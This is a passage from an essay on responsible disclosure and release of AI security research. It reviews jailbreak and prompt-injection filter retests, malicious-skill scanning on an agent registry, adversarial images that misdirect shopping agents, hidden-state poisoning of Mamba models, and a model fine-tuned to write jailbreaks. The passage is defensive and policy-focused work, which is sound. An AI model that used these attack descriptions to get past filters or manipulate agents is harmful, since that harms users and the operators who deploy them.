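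The defences may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. When they tested filters, their search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a criminal often wouldn't see. They accept that filters are cheap to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Given what hackers were pasting into Gemini, such attacks may be a large share of those a small company faces.

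In a net risk calculation, the share of protected deployments therefore depends on the attacker. A filter might protect a shop against a bored teenager but not against a professional thief. Researchers who justify publication with a new defence should say which attackers it has stopped. They should also have tried to break it themselves, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

The retest, like Carlini's attack on Glaze, helps people who can't fix a weak protection but can stop relying on it. The filters included Google's Model Armor, a commercial product, and PromptGuard, which anyone can download. Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals could misuse their automated attack, but argue that silence would leave people with a false sense of security. The team's membership also counts in their favour, because it included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had little commercial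 reason to embarrass their own industry.

Their experiments don't show how many people install such defences.

### Scanning on ClawHub

ClawHub has adopted automated scanning on a large scale. Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined how well it works in *After the Party*, comparing the registry's listings, which they captured in June 2026, with records from March.

The scanners had to keep up with a registry that grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days. Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85% contained signs of a sensitive ability such as running commands or using passwords. Few people were checking skills by hand, as 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment.

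Nearly every skill had results from three scanners. One uses a language model, one looks for suspicious patterns in the files, and the third is VirusTotal, a service that combines results from many antivirus programs. Of the 61,990 skills that all three checked, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three. The language model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 of them.

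To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a human should review.

| Scanner | Concerning skills it flagged | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with | Other skills it correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
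| Pattern search | 21.7% | 74.8% | 95.4% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 50.7% | 84.5% |

Reviewers still had concerns about roughly 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so three clean results on ClawHub do not mean a skill is safe.

The figures are a little unfair to the scanners because the reviewers' concerns weren't limited to malice and could include careless handling of money or private data. VirusTotal looks mainly for malware, so it wouldn't be expected to flag some of these skills. The sample also came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files hadn't changed since March, and Xiong and Zhang don't claim the same rates for the whole registry.

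Removing skills is harder to assess than flagging them. Of the listings visible in June, 97.5% were still there in July. The other 1,601 were gone, but their authors may have withdrawn some of them, and the count doesn't show how many were dangerous. About a third of the June listings had a visible moderation record.

Between March and June, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible and the registry stopped showing users' comments, which made outside scrutiny harder. Xiong and Zhang could continue because they had saved copies. The operator may have had good reasons, such as not hosting malware in a public archive, but a researcher who starts today can't repeat the comparison.

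None of these measurements shows whether scanning reduced theft. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many people lost passwords or money before and after ClawHub introduced each scanner. The number of malicious skills detected is a poor substitute, since it can rise because the scanners have improved. If the sample is typical, the language-model scanner would also let through roughly four in ten concerning skills, so a thief could keep uploading variants until one passed.

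### Attacks after disclosure in ordinary software

Researchers have studied attacks on ordinary software for much longer. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers set up only to attract attacks. On average, public flaws with a patch drew more attacks than flaws that were secret or had no patch yet. When a vendor patched a flaw that hadn't been public before, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers probably compared the old program with the new one to work out what had changed, then targeted people who hadn't updated.

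Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

This supports Rescorla's pessimism, because his argument is strongest when secret attacks do much less damage than public ones. But more attacks don't always mean more harm. Secret attacks often target carefully chosen victims, such as a journalist or a government office, and one of these may suffer more than thousands of people whose antivirus program blocks a clumsy copy of the attack. Bilge and Dumitraş also looked only at flaws that somebody was already exploiting. Disclosure gave the victims of those attacks their first chance of protection, after most of a year.

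Disclosure also puts pressure on vendors. In a 2010 study of patch releases, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Disclosure therefore brings a fix sooner, but it also attracts attackers, and whether it protects users overall depends on how many of them install the fix.

Users now have much less time to install a patch before attackers exploit the flaw. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. These figures exclude flaws that attackers had exploited before the patch. VulnCheck, which keeps a list of exploited flaws, reports a similar trend. Of the flaws it added in 2024, 23.6% had been exploited on or before the day they were published,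 compared with 32.1% of those added in the first half of 2025. Both series end before 2026, and AI tools that help write attacks have probably shortened the time since.

The two trends have different implications for publication. If attackers need only five days to exploit a patched flaw, a user who updates once a month is exposed for weeks. Publishing details on the day of the patch is then more dangerous than it was in 2018. But if attackers were already using a flaw before anyone published it, publication warned everyone else and gave those attackers no new information. An author who knows only that exploitation has become faster can't tell which case applies.

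The technical details published about a flaw can matter more than the announcement that it exists. Mandiant describes a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, an add-on for online shops, that became public in March 2023. Large-scale attacks began only in July, soon after other people published a technical explanation and working code to exploit it. This is only one case, and Mandiant also describes a flaw in Fortinet's software that attackers left alone for about three months after such code appeared.

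The record of attacks on ordinary software probably understates the danger for open models in one respect, because downloaded models are harder to patch. It may overstate the danger for agents, because an attacker can exploit one web server flaw at thousands of companies in an afternoon, while an attack on a shopping agent may need a different method for each shop. Attacks often increase when details of a flaw or a fix appear, so the most useful lesson is that protection helps much more if it reaches users before then than if it arrives a month later.

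### The missing comparison

Suppose a paper describes an attack on shopping agents, and fraud against them doubles in the following year. Thieves may have learned the method from the paper, or they might have found it without help. Fraud may also have doubled because twice as many people had shopping agents. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how much fraud there would have been that year without the paper.

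The benefits of publication are even harder to count. If a developer reads the paper and builds a more secure agent, nobody records the thefts this prevents. A theft that does happen leaves a victim, a police report and perhaps a news story, so any tally of known cases will tend to make publication look worse than it is.

Other gaps in the evidence make publication look better than it is. Criminals don't disclose where they learned their methods. A campaign as crude as ClawHavoc is relatively easy to discover, but one that used a subtle adversarial image might be mistaken for an ordinary error by the agent. The small number of known crimes based on academic methods could mean that such crimes are rare or that victims don't recognise them.

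Comparing flaws that researchers published with flaws that they kept quiet wouldn't reliably show how dangerous publication is, since researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. They may publish the ones they consider harmless, which would make publication look safer than it is, or the ones that criminals are already exploiting, which would make it look more dangerous.

Researchers can answer some narrower questions. They could run decoy agents with invented inboxes and count how often a particular attack arrives before and after a paper describes it. They could also search captured malware for code copied from a paper's public files. Either method could show that criminals had taken up the work, but not how many of them would otherwise have given up and how many would have used something else.

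## Reporting a flaw in a model that cannot be recalled

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw to the people who can protect users before making the attack public. The practice developed for ordinary software, where a developer can replace a faulty program with a repaired one. It works less well for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall those copies.

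### Disclosure for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher finds that a photo-editing app can expose its users' files. Disclosure usually takes five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the developer to reproduce it.
2. The developer confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it. The flaw often gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to it by the same name.
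3. The developer writes and tests a fix.
4. The two sides agree on a date for going public.
5. On that date the developer releases the fix and the researcher publishes the details. Users install the fix, or their devices do it for them.

The researcher normally sets a deadline at the start so the developer can't delay publication forever. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, allows 90 days. If the flaw is fixed in that time, the team generally waits 30 days after the fix so people can install it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally allows 45 days. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher can publish anyway, so users at least know to be careful.

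### Flaws in the weights

The first two steps still work for an open-weight model. Confirmation may be easier than usual, because the developer and the researcher can run the same file.

A programmer can often find and change the faulty line in an app, but a model's tendency to misread altered images is spread across billions of parameters, and nobody knows which ones to edit. The developer usually has to train the model further, which can weaken its other abilities and may correct its responses only to the examples in the report.

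Even a good retrained version doesn't replace the old weights that people have already downloaded. It is a separate file of many gigabytes that each user has to download and test. Taking the old file off a website only stops new downloads from that page. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the model-hosting site Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people put copies back.

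Repairing an open model also doesn't fix the models derived from it. If a clothes shop has trained an open model further on its own catalogue, the shop's version probably has the original's weaknesses, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for closely related models. To get the developer's repair, the shop would have to start again from the repaired model and repeat its own training.

Releasing a fixed version of an open model mainly helps against attacks on models that other people run, since a criminal can keep using the flawed version on their own computer. Developers can therefore do much more with a report about an attack on someone else's agent than with one about misuse of the attacker's own copy.

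An agreed disclosure date loses much of its purpose for an open model, because there is no day on which most users become safe. The researcher and the developer can still agree on smaller steps, such as a warning on the model's download page, a filter for people who run the model as a service, and a test that the next model must pass.

### Flaws outside the weights

Agent software is much closer to the photo-editing app. OpenClaw's developers can release a corrected version, which removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. A registry's operators can hide a malicious skill within minutes of reading a report, although downloaded copies remain until someone deletes them.

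Developers can also fix some flaws that seem to belong to a model by changing the software that loads it. Some older model file formats can carry hidden code that runs when somebody opens the file. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, the widely used programming library PyTorch has restricted by default what such a file can do. This protects people who update PyTorch, even though the dangerous files still exist.

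Jailbreaks have no equally simple fix. A filter in front of the model will stop some of them, but a determined attacker could get past most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues retested.

### Warnings that don't reach users

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens after a public warning. They took 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged by January 2026, mostly because of what the files might do when loaded or run, and looked for the models in four places.

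| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models found there | How far they had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| The starting point for another model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The first row needs careful reading because the most frequently mentioned model, found in 350 repositories, is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A mention also doesn't prove that anyone loads the model, and Nguyen and colleagues describe their counts as potential exposure.

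The next most common is a real product, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications. People had built 24 models from it. Only four had moved to a safer file format, and the scanner hadn't checked most of the 24.

The team also examined how programs load flagged models. They judged 553 of the 554 relevant places in the code they analysed unsafe for the flaw in question. In 272 of these, the programmer used a loading function that lacked the relevant safeguard, and in 261 the programmer omitted or disabled an available one. None of the recurring patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether anyone had tampered with it.

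The count of 553 unsafe uses is probably too high. The team treated some code as unsafe because it didn't turn on PyTorch's protection, but recent versions of PyTorch turn it on by default. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper also noted that it provides no evidence that anyone could exploit these uses.

I expect weaknesses in a model's weights to last longer than unsafe model files. The owner of an unsafe file can often convert it to a safer format without retraining the model. If people keep using flagged files when the fix is that easy, a jailbreak whose fix requires retraining is unlikely to disappear faster.

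The warnings seem to fail partly because programmers don't see them. GitHub's Dependabot alerts a program's owner when the program relies on a software package with a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found nothing equivalent for models, so the warning stays on a web page that a programmer may have last visited years ago. They suggest showing a warning at the moment of download and strengthening the few loading functions that many AI tools share.

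The paper's ethics appendix notes that the flaws were already public, so there was nothing new to disclose to the model hosts. It doesn't mention warning the owners of the 5,040 repositories. Writing to all of them would have meant many pointless messages, especially about the dummy model, but a note to the few dozen most active projects would have been worthwhile.

### Whom to tell

The right recipient is whoever can reduce the risk soonest, and often there are several.

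| Recipient | When to tell them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weakness is in the weights | Warn users, protect their own hosted version, and test later models for the weakness |
| Model host | A file is dangerous to load, or someone has uploaded a hostile model | Flag or remove the file |
| Makers of derived models | Their model has probably inherited the weakness | Warn their users, add a filter, or rebuild from a repaired model |
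| Framework maintainers | Software that loads models or runs agents makes the attack possible | Release a patch or a safer default setting |
| Registry operator | A skill is malicious, or the registry's checks have a gap | Hide the skill, block the account, or close the gap |
| National coordinator | Many organisations are affected, or the responsible one can't be found or doesn't answer | Find the right contacts and pass on the report |

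An altered picture might make a shopping agent that runs on an open model pay the wrong seller. The researcher who finds this flaw should tell the model's developer, who may need months to train a better version. The researcher should also tell the people who maintain the agent software, because they could protect users sooner by making it ask for confirmation before every payment, perhaps by the end of the week.

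Nobody can contact the makers of every derived model, since many don't say what they built on. Contacting a few may be enough. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the 24 models built from the text classifier received 11,925 of the 22,963 downloads of all 419 derived models.

USENIX suggests using a coordinator such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) when a flaw is widespread or a fix involves many organisations. Open models often meet both conditions. A coordinator can't repair the model either, but it usually has better contacts than a doctoral student.

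### Trying to get an answer

Disclosure can be hard work even when the recipient is a large company with a closed model. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes reporting a jailbreak to three such companies.

He wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful feedback. He couldn't find another official route for reporting jailbreaks, so he took individual researchers' email addresses from Anthropic's papers. One answered, received a detailed report, and promised to pass it to the right teams. He contacted OpenAI through a web form on 20 May and got a reply within days. He gave its support team a full transcript and an explanation, and they passed his findings to the teams responsible. He reported the problem to Google twice on the same day through the Gemini app and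 heard nothing.

Rivasseau needed an email address, a web form, a button in an app and some luck to report the same flaw to three companies. He adds that jailbreaks rarely qualify for explicit rewards and don't receive CVE numbers, so a researcher has little to show for the effort and the public has no standard record of the flaw. This is one person's account, and a company may read a report without replying.

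Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* that they sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, before submitting their paper. This is more detail than many papers give, but they describe the process only as still under way, so a reader can't tell whether anyone replied or changed anything.

They also tested Llama 3, but Meta isn't on their list. This omission may matter less than it seems, because one version they used was a derived model whose makers had deliberately removed its restrictions, and Meta could hardly have repaired it. Meta might still have wanted to know about an attack that worked on so many other companies' models.

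### What to put in a report

Shayne Longpre and colleagues tried to make this process less haphazard in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. They wanted AI companies to run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and offer a safe harbour. They also called for a shared centre to send each report to every organisation it concerns.

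The centre would be particularly useful for open models, since an attack that transfers between models may affect ten developers who have never heard of the researcher. It would need good security, because it would hold a collection of attacks that still work. Rivasseau's experience a year later suggests that even the simpler proposals hadn't become normal practice.

Until they do, a researcher can write a report that any recipient can use. It should identify the exact model, preferably by the file's checksum (a short code calculated from its contents), because several different files may share a name. It should also give the software version and settings, one example that reproduces the problem, and the number of attempts. "The agent bought the wrong item in 37 of 200 trials, and in 3 of 200 with the original picture" is much more useful than "we can jailbreak your model".

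The report should then explain who could be harmed, what access an attacker would need, and whether the same method works on other models. It helps to say whether the method is already public and who else has been told. A suggested remedy is welcome, even a partial one. The researcher should end with a planned publication date and a contact who will still be there in three months, so a student about to graduate may not be suitable.

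### When silence is defensible

In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested an automated jailbreak method on 36 models from 11 families and told none of the vendors before submission. They acknowledge this and give three reasons.

Their first reason is that the harmful requests came from public benchmarks, which vendors already use to test their models. This is weak, because a vendor that knows the requests may not know which wording currently gets them answered. Their second reason, that the method draws on published techniques, is stronger because a vendor's safety team can read the same papers, though a new combination of old techniques could still surprise the team.

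The third reason given is that the paper leaves out the full set of successful attacks. This may protect the public, but it doesn't justify withholding the attacks from the vendors, who could use them to improve their models.

Alotaibi and Ahmed offer to share the attacks, along with the model versions, test dates and settings, with any affected vendor that asks. But a vendor has to know about the paper before it can ask, and about a dozen emails would have been enough to inform them. In future, they intend to notify vendors first if their results include previously unreported attack structures.

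I think publishing without notifying anyone first is defensible when the flaw is of a known kind, those who would receive the report already test for it, and the paper gives attackers little new. Another role-playing jailbreak, when dozens are already known, would often qualify. But an outsider usually can't see what a company tests for, so sending a short message is safer when in doubt.

Unnecessary reports burden the people who have to read them, especially volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, ended their reward scheme in January 2026 after receiving a great many poor reports, many of them written with AI. A researcher whose software has found 500 variants of one jailbreak should send a single summary with a few examples. An abandoned model may have no developer to write to, but its host is worth telling if people are still downloading it.

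### How long to wait

Conferences disagree about when disclosure should begin. USENIX expects researchers to disclose a flaw as soon as they find it, and may reject their paper if they waited until after submission and can't argue convincingly that the delay was better for users. It reasons that an attacker could find the same flaw in the meantime, and that a fix may take a while.

*Ethics and Etiquette*, the rules for the 2027 Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference, takes a more relaxed approach adapted from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Authors must describe what they have done or plan to do about a flaw, but they don't have to tell anyone about it before submission. The committee considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication sufficient.

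The two rules can differ by months. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in June 2026 and publishes it when the conference opens on 8 February 2027. Under the USENIX rule, the researcher should tell the developer in June, but the other rule would allow them to wait until 25 December.

USENIX has the better rule for anything a developer can patch, because an early report gives users more time and is almost no burden on the researcher. Under either rule, the researcher should measure the wait up to the day the paper first appears online, since attackers also read preprints. Wang and colleagues' jailbreak paper appeared in June, more than four months after their reports, and Rivasseau's appeared in September, more than three months after his messages of 20 May, so both waits were longer than 90 days.

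For a flaw in agent software, 90 days between reporting and publication is a reasonable starting point, but the period should be shorter if criminals are already using the flaw. Researchers should report a malicious skill to its registry immediately, and users shouldn't have to wait for a conference to learn about it.

Disclosure deadlines are harder to set for model weights. Financial Cryptography and Data Security allows a longer wait in exceptional cases, for example when the affected companies show that the flaw was unknown and that they need more time to get the full remedy to users. The full remedy never reaches everyone who has downloaded a model's weights, so companies could use this argument to keep a flaw secret forever. It makes more sense to allow 45 to 90 days for measures that are still possible, such as adding warnings and filters.

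If nobody replies, the researcher can try another address after two weeks and a coordinator after a month. When the 90-day disclosure period ends, they still have to decide whether publication would reduce harm. If the attack is new and there is still no defense against it, it may be better to publish the finding without the working details.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU and legally requires some companies to report flaws. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other rules from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties also cover products that were already on the market.

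A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. It must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the flaw, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have a similar timetable.

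These duties fall on manufacturers, so a university group that finds a jailbreak has no deadline under the Act. A successful laboratory test doesn't trigger the manufacturer's deadline either, because a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission.

The Act doesn't cover free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity, so it probably wouldn't have applied to OpenClaw when it was one programmer's hobby. Foundations that support open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines under the Act. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market.

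A company that sells a product built from free components is responsible for the whole product. If a shop-software firm sells an agent based on OpenClaw and thieves exploit a flaw in it, the firm must report the flaw, though OpenClaw's volunteers may not have to. From December 2027, such a firm must also tell a component's maintainers when it finds a flaw in that component, so projects that can't afford a security team should get useful reports.

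It is less clear how the Act applies to weights alone, because the Act defines software as computer code, and a file of parameters is arguably data until a program runs it. The same model inside a commercial app is easier to classify, because the app is plainly a product. Someone who uploads a free model as a hobby probably has no reporting duty in either case, so the researcher who finds the flaw may be the only person likely to report it.

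## Choosing which code, data and models to release

Once researchers have warned the people who can fix a flaw, they have to decide what to make public. A project usually produces several things that they can release separately. For example, a team that can make a shopping agent pay the wrong seller could publish the finding (this agent has this weakness), the method (how the attack works), the code that carries it out, the attack data (the prompts or images that worked), and any model the team altered, such as one it trained to write attacks.

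### What each part gives away

The team has five options for each part.

| Option | Cost to other researchers | What it denies an attacker who has read the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | None | Nothing |
| Redaction | They can follow the argument but may not get the same numbers | The missing details, which a skilled attacker can often work out |
| Delay | They can't check the result until the release date | Time, which helps only if someone uses it to protect people |
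| Access on request | Some wait, and some never get an answer | Ready-made material, unless they lie successfully or someone leaks it |
| Withholding | They have to rebuild the material or trust the authors | Ready-made material, but not the idea |

Users need the finding most, since they can't stop relying on a vulnerable agent if nobody warns them. The team can delay publishing the finding while a developer prepares a patch. It could also redact the product's name, but then the product's users won't know the warning is for them. Sharing the finding only on request hardly works, because one sentence is enough to leak it. Withholding the finding makes sense only when nobody could act on it.

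The method matters most to people who build other models, because they need to know why the attack works to check their own. If a paper withholds the method altogether, they learn little more than that the attack exists. A redacted paper can explain the cause and omit the settings that make the attack reliable. A skilled attacker may still find those settings by experiment, and reviewers will struggle to judge the reported success rate without them. The team could also send the full method to a few developers on request, or publish it after a delay.

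Code mainly helps people who couldn't have written it themselves, so withholding it hinders a petty fraudster more than a professional, though AI coding tools have probably narrowed that difference. Withholding code also seriously hampers research, because small details of a program can change the results, and a later team that gets a different success rate won't know whether it made a mistake. A good way to redact code is to release the part that measures attacks without the part that creates them. The attack code can be released later or shared with other researchers on request.

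Whether the data or the code is riskier to release depends on the attack. Jailbreak prompts are often riskier than the code because anyone can paste them into a chatbot. With altered product photographs, the code is riskier because it would work on any product, while an altered photograph of a sweatshirt is useful only to someone who sells that sweatshirt. A team can limit the jailbreak data it releases by publishing a small sample or by showing that the method works on harmless requests. It can also share the full set only on request, or wait to publish it until developers have trained their models against it.

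An altered model calls for the most caution, because the team can't recall it and it can keep producing new attacks. Nobody can usefully redact a file of weights, and a delay helps only if the model becomes less useful in the meantime. Giving out copies on request risks a permanent leak. The team could instead keep the model on its own server and let other researchers query it, which allows some checking but costs money to maintain. If the team withholds the model but publishes the training settings, well-equipped groups can rebuild it.

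If the team is unsure, it should hold the material back for now, since it can always release it later.

### The conflict with open-science rules

Conferences push authors towards full release, because readers can't check a result without the material behind it. USENIX introduced an open-science policy in 2025. For its 2026 security conference, it required authors to share the artefacts needed to evaluate their papers, such as code and data, at submission.

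USENIX lets authors keep an artefact back because of its licence, to protect the people they studied, or to stop attackers from using a method before defences are in place. They have to give the reason in an appendix on open science. Authors therefore don't have to publish a working attack, but they may still worry that a reviewer who can't run the code will doubt the results.

The exception for attacks fits ordinary software better than open models, because it can end once the software is patched, whereas no defence reaches every downloaded copy of a model. An author who relies on the exception should therefore state when it would end, such as 90 days after a patch to the agent software, or admit that there is no plan to release the code.

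Authors also need to decide what to release before they submit, because USENIX makes acceptance conditional on the continued public availability of any artefact they provide at submission. If a team uploads everything to satisfy reviewers and later learns that its attack works on a commercial agent, it can't remove the code without putting the paper at risk. Read literally, the condition also covers a copy meant only for reviewers, so a team that wants to share one should ask the chairs first.

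Authors can ask for an embargo, but it lasts only until the conference opens. It could delay a paper from the first round of 2026 by almost seven months, from 15 January to 12 August. Papers from the second round appear on the opening day anyway.

Reviewers often don't need the most dangerous artefact. They can check the team's arithmetic with a table that records whether each trial succeeded, and a harmless version of the attack can show them that the program runs. Neither proves that the harmful version worked as often as the team claims, but together they reduce how much reviewers must take on trust.

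### Publishing or withholding attack data

In June 2026, Gallivanone and colleagues released their entire PHANTOM dataset of attacks, each of which pairs an image with a prompt. Creating such attacks takes a lot of computing power, and the researchers wanted groups that couldn't afford it to be able to test models and compare results. For example, a three-person company could use the dataset to test its filter without renting expensive processors.

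The dataset saves attackers the same expense. An automated judge rated one type of attack successful 78% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 83% on GPT-5.5. These rates somewhat overstate the danger, since the judge could count a long, mostly harmless answer as a success if it contained some harmful content. Still, someone with no skill could try these attacks on a commercial chatbot.

Gallivanone and colleagues list content warnings, category labels and structured metadata as their protections against misuse. These help honest users avoid disturbing material, but they don't limit who can download it, and the labels also help attackers find the category they want. The team writes that people should handle sensitive categories, including child safety, under institutional safeguards. A dataset's owners could enforce this by publishing the other categories and releasing the sensitive ones only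 on request.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) made nearly the opposite choice in *ADVERSA*, a study in which one model tried to jailbreak three closed models over 15 conversations and succeeded in four. The paper describes the general approaches that worked, such as claiming an academic purpose, but omits the successful prompts and two of the five harmful goals. Owiredu-Ashley argues that publishing the exact wording could help attackers without a matching benefit to research.

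That is reasonable for the prompts by themselves, but Owiredu-Ashley also lists the attacking model as part of the release. This model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained on 10,724 examples so that it would stop refusing to write attacks. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of such requests in early tests, so the trained model removes a real obstacle. If anyone can download it, withholding four old prompts does little to protect people, because the model can write new ones.

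Criminals can already download other models without safety training, so releasing this one may add little risk. But if only the model or the prompts were to stay private, it should have been the model. Releasing the prompts would have let other researchers check the four successes, and the developers of the three closed models could have blocked the prompts before release.

A team can also carelessly release material it meant to redact. The study's logs recorded every prompt and reply. Owiredu-Ashley lists conversation logs among the released material but also writes that the generated content was not distributed, so it isn't clear how much of each conversation the public logs contain. A team that removes something from its paper should also check for it in the logs, example files and earlier versions of the code, and tell readers exactly what is missing.

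### "It is already public"

The claim that a release gives attackers nothing new is true only if people could already get the same thing in an equally usable form. This isn't the case when the release gathers scattered pieces, repairs code that didn't work, or turns a description into a finished tool. One test is to give a colleague outside the project a search engine and a day to reproduce the attack. If they fail, the release adds something for an attacker of similar skill.

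*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys attacks that rely on diffusion models, a type of AI model best known for generating images. Alotaibi and Ahmed defend the survey by arguing that the papers it covers are public, and that a clearer overview helps defenders more than it helps adversaries who would read several dozen papers anyway. The survey explains how the attacks work without reproducing harmful prompts, model outputs or attack code.

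Their argument is right about determined adversaries, but a petty fraudster wouldn't read several dozen papers. Alotaibi and Ahmed narrowed 154 candidates to fifty, and their public catalogue includes links to code, which saves such a person a lot of searching. The argument also doesn't cover the combinations of techniques they point out that nobody has published.

Publishing the survey still seems defensible, because other researchers are the people most able to use a list of untried research ideas, and Alotaibi and Ahmed put questions about testing defences before questions about building stronger attacks. The argument is weaker for a dataset like PHANTOM, because its attack methods were already public but its finished images were not.

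### "Attackers would find it anyway"

In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) studied models that keep a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every earlier word. They found that certain short phrases can make such a model lose information it has already read. They published the code and a benchmark, arguing that secrecy would leave developers unaware of threats that determined adversaries "could independently discover".

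Their simplest attack supports this claim. It requires no access to the model's parameters, and its phrases resemble those people already use for prompt injection, so someone could find it by accident. The claim is less convincing for their optimised attacks, which took up to 100,000 queries per run.

The best evidence that attackers would find a method on their own is usually that someone else already has, such as another research group or a criminal whose malware contains it. It is also evidence if the method is a small change to a popular attack. Attackers probably wouldn't find a method that depends on rare access or very expensive computing, or one that many capable people have looked for and missed. If attackers would need two years to find the method, a team could use part of that time to help developers prepare.

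The argument also supports publishing some parts more than others. Developers need the finding to know that they are at risk and a benchmark to measure that risk, but neither requires a program that produces stronger attacks. In the case of Le Mercier and colleagues, openness seems reasonable because the simple attack needs hardly any code. They also developed a detector that defenders can use to find poisoned documents.

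### "For research use only"

A statement of intended use restricts people only if binding terms support it and someone is prepared to enforce them. Le Mercier and colleagues state that their material is for defensive research, but they released the code under the MIT licence and the benchmark under CC BY 4.0. Both licences allow use for almost any purpose, including commercial use, as long as users keep the required credit or notices, so the statement is only a request.

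A binding restriction wouldn't stop a thief, who is already willing to break the law. It might influence a legitimate company that sells hacking tools, or give a hosting site grounds to remove a copy. But it could also discourage useful work, since a cautious lawyer might forbid a company's staff from testing its product with "research only" data.

Code and data may need different terms. The *StructAttack Dataset*, a collection of attacks that pair text with images, applies the MIT licence only to its own code because the data include material derived from other people's benchmarks. A team that builds on someone else's prompts or pictures should check that it has the right to republish them.

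### Running access on request

The simplest arrangement is for the author to answer requests. This needs no setup, but access then depends on one person, who may change jobs, refuse a critic or favour a friend. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, offers summaries of the two omitted goals to "verified AI safety researchers" without explaining what counts as verification.

A university or research institute could run the scheme for longer and let more than one person decide. Hosting sites can provide the tools for controlling access. Hugging Face, for example, lets a dataset's owner approve each download request, but the owner still has to decide whom to trust. The shared centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed for reports of AI flaws could also take on this work.

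Whoever runs the scheme should check who the applicant is, what they plan to do, and how they will store the material. A university email address proves only that someone has an account. A short call about the planned experiment is harder to fake, and applicants can sign an agreement not to pass the material on. These checks make sense for a new attack on agents that handle money, but they would be excessive for a few old jailbreaks.

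Strict checks also shut out honest people. A hobbyist who maintains a popular skill may need to test it but have no publications to show. Researchers at universities the author has never heard of may have similar trouble, as may journalists. A rule that accepted only funded laboratories would have excluded Owiredu-Ashley, who ran the experiment independently and without institutional funding. A reference from someone known in the field is a fairer alternative, though newcomers may not have one.

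Every approved copy also increases the chance of a leak. For many defenders, the team can run the tests itself instead of handing out copies. A company could send in its filter, and the team could report what share of the private attacks got through. This takes more work than sending a file, but the attacks stay private and the company still learns what it needs.

An offer to share material on request should state who decides, by what criteria and how quickly, and who will take over if that person leaves. If nobody answers requests, the authors are in effect withholding the material, and readers should judge the paper accordingly.

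### A short procedure, and the simulated shop

A team can make these decisions in an hour or two, preferably before it submits the paper:

1. List every part of the project separately, including logs and altered models.
2. For each part, name someone who needs it and what they would do with it.
3. Ask what the part would let a likely attacker do that the rest of the paper wouldn't.
4. If that is very little, release the part in full. Otherwise, look for a redacted, delayed or restricted version that still meets the need in step 2.
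5. If no version does more good than harm, withhold the part. USENIX accepts that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish at all.
6. Write down the reasons, what would change the decision, and a date to review it.

Paredes La Torre's simulated shop is a fairly easy case. Researchers need it to test other agents and defences under the same conditions. A dishonest seller could also practise in it, but could instead build a mock shop or use a real one. The simulated shop should therefore be public, provided the author has the right to share the product photographs.

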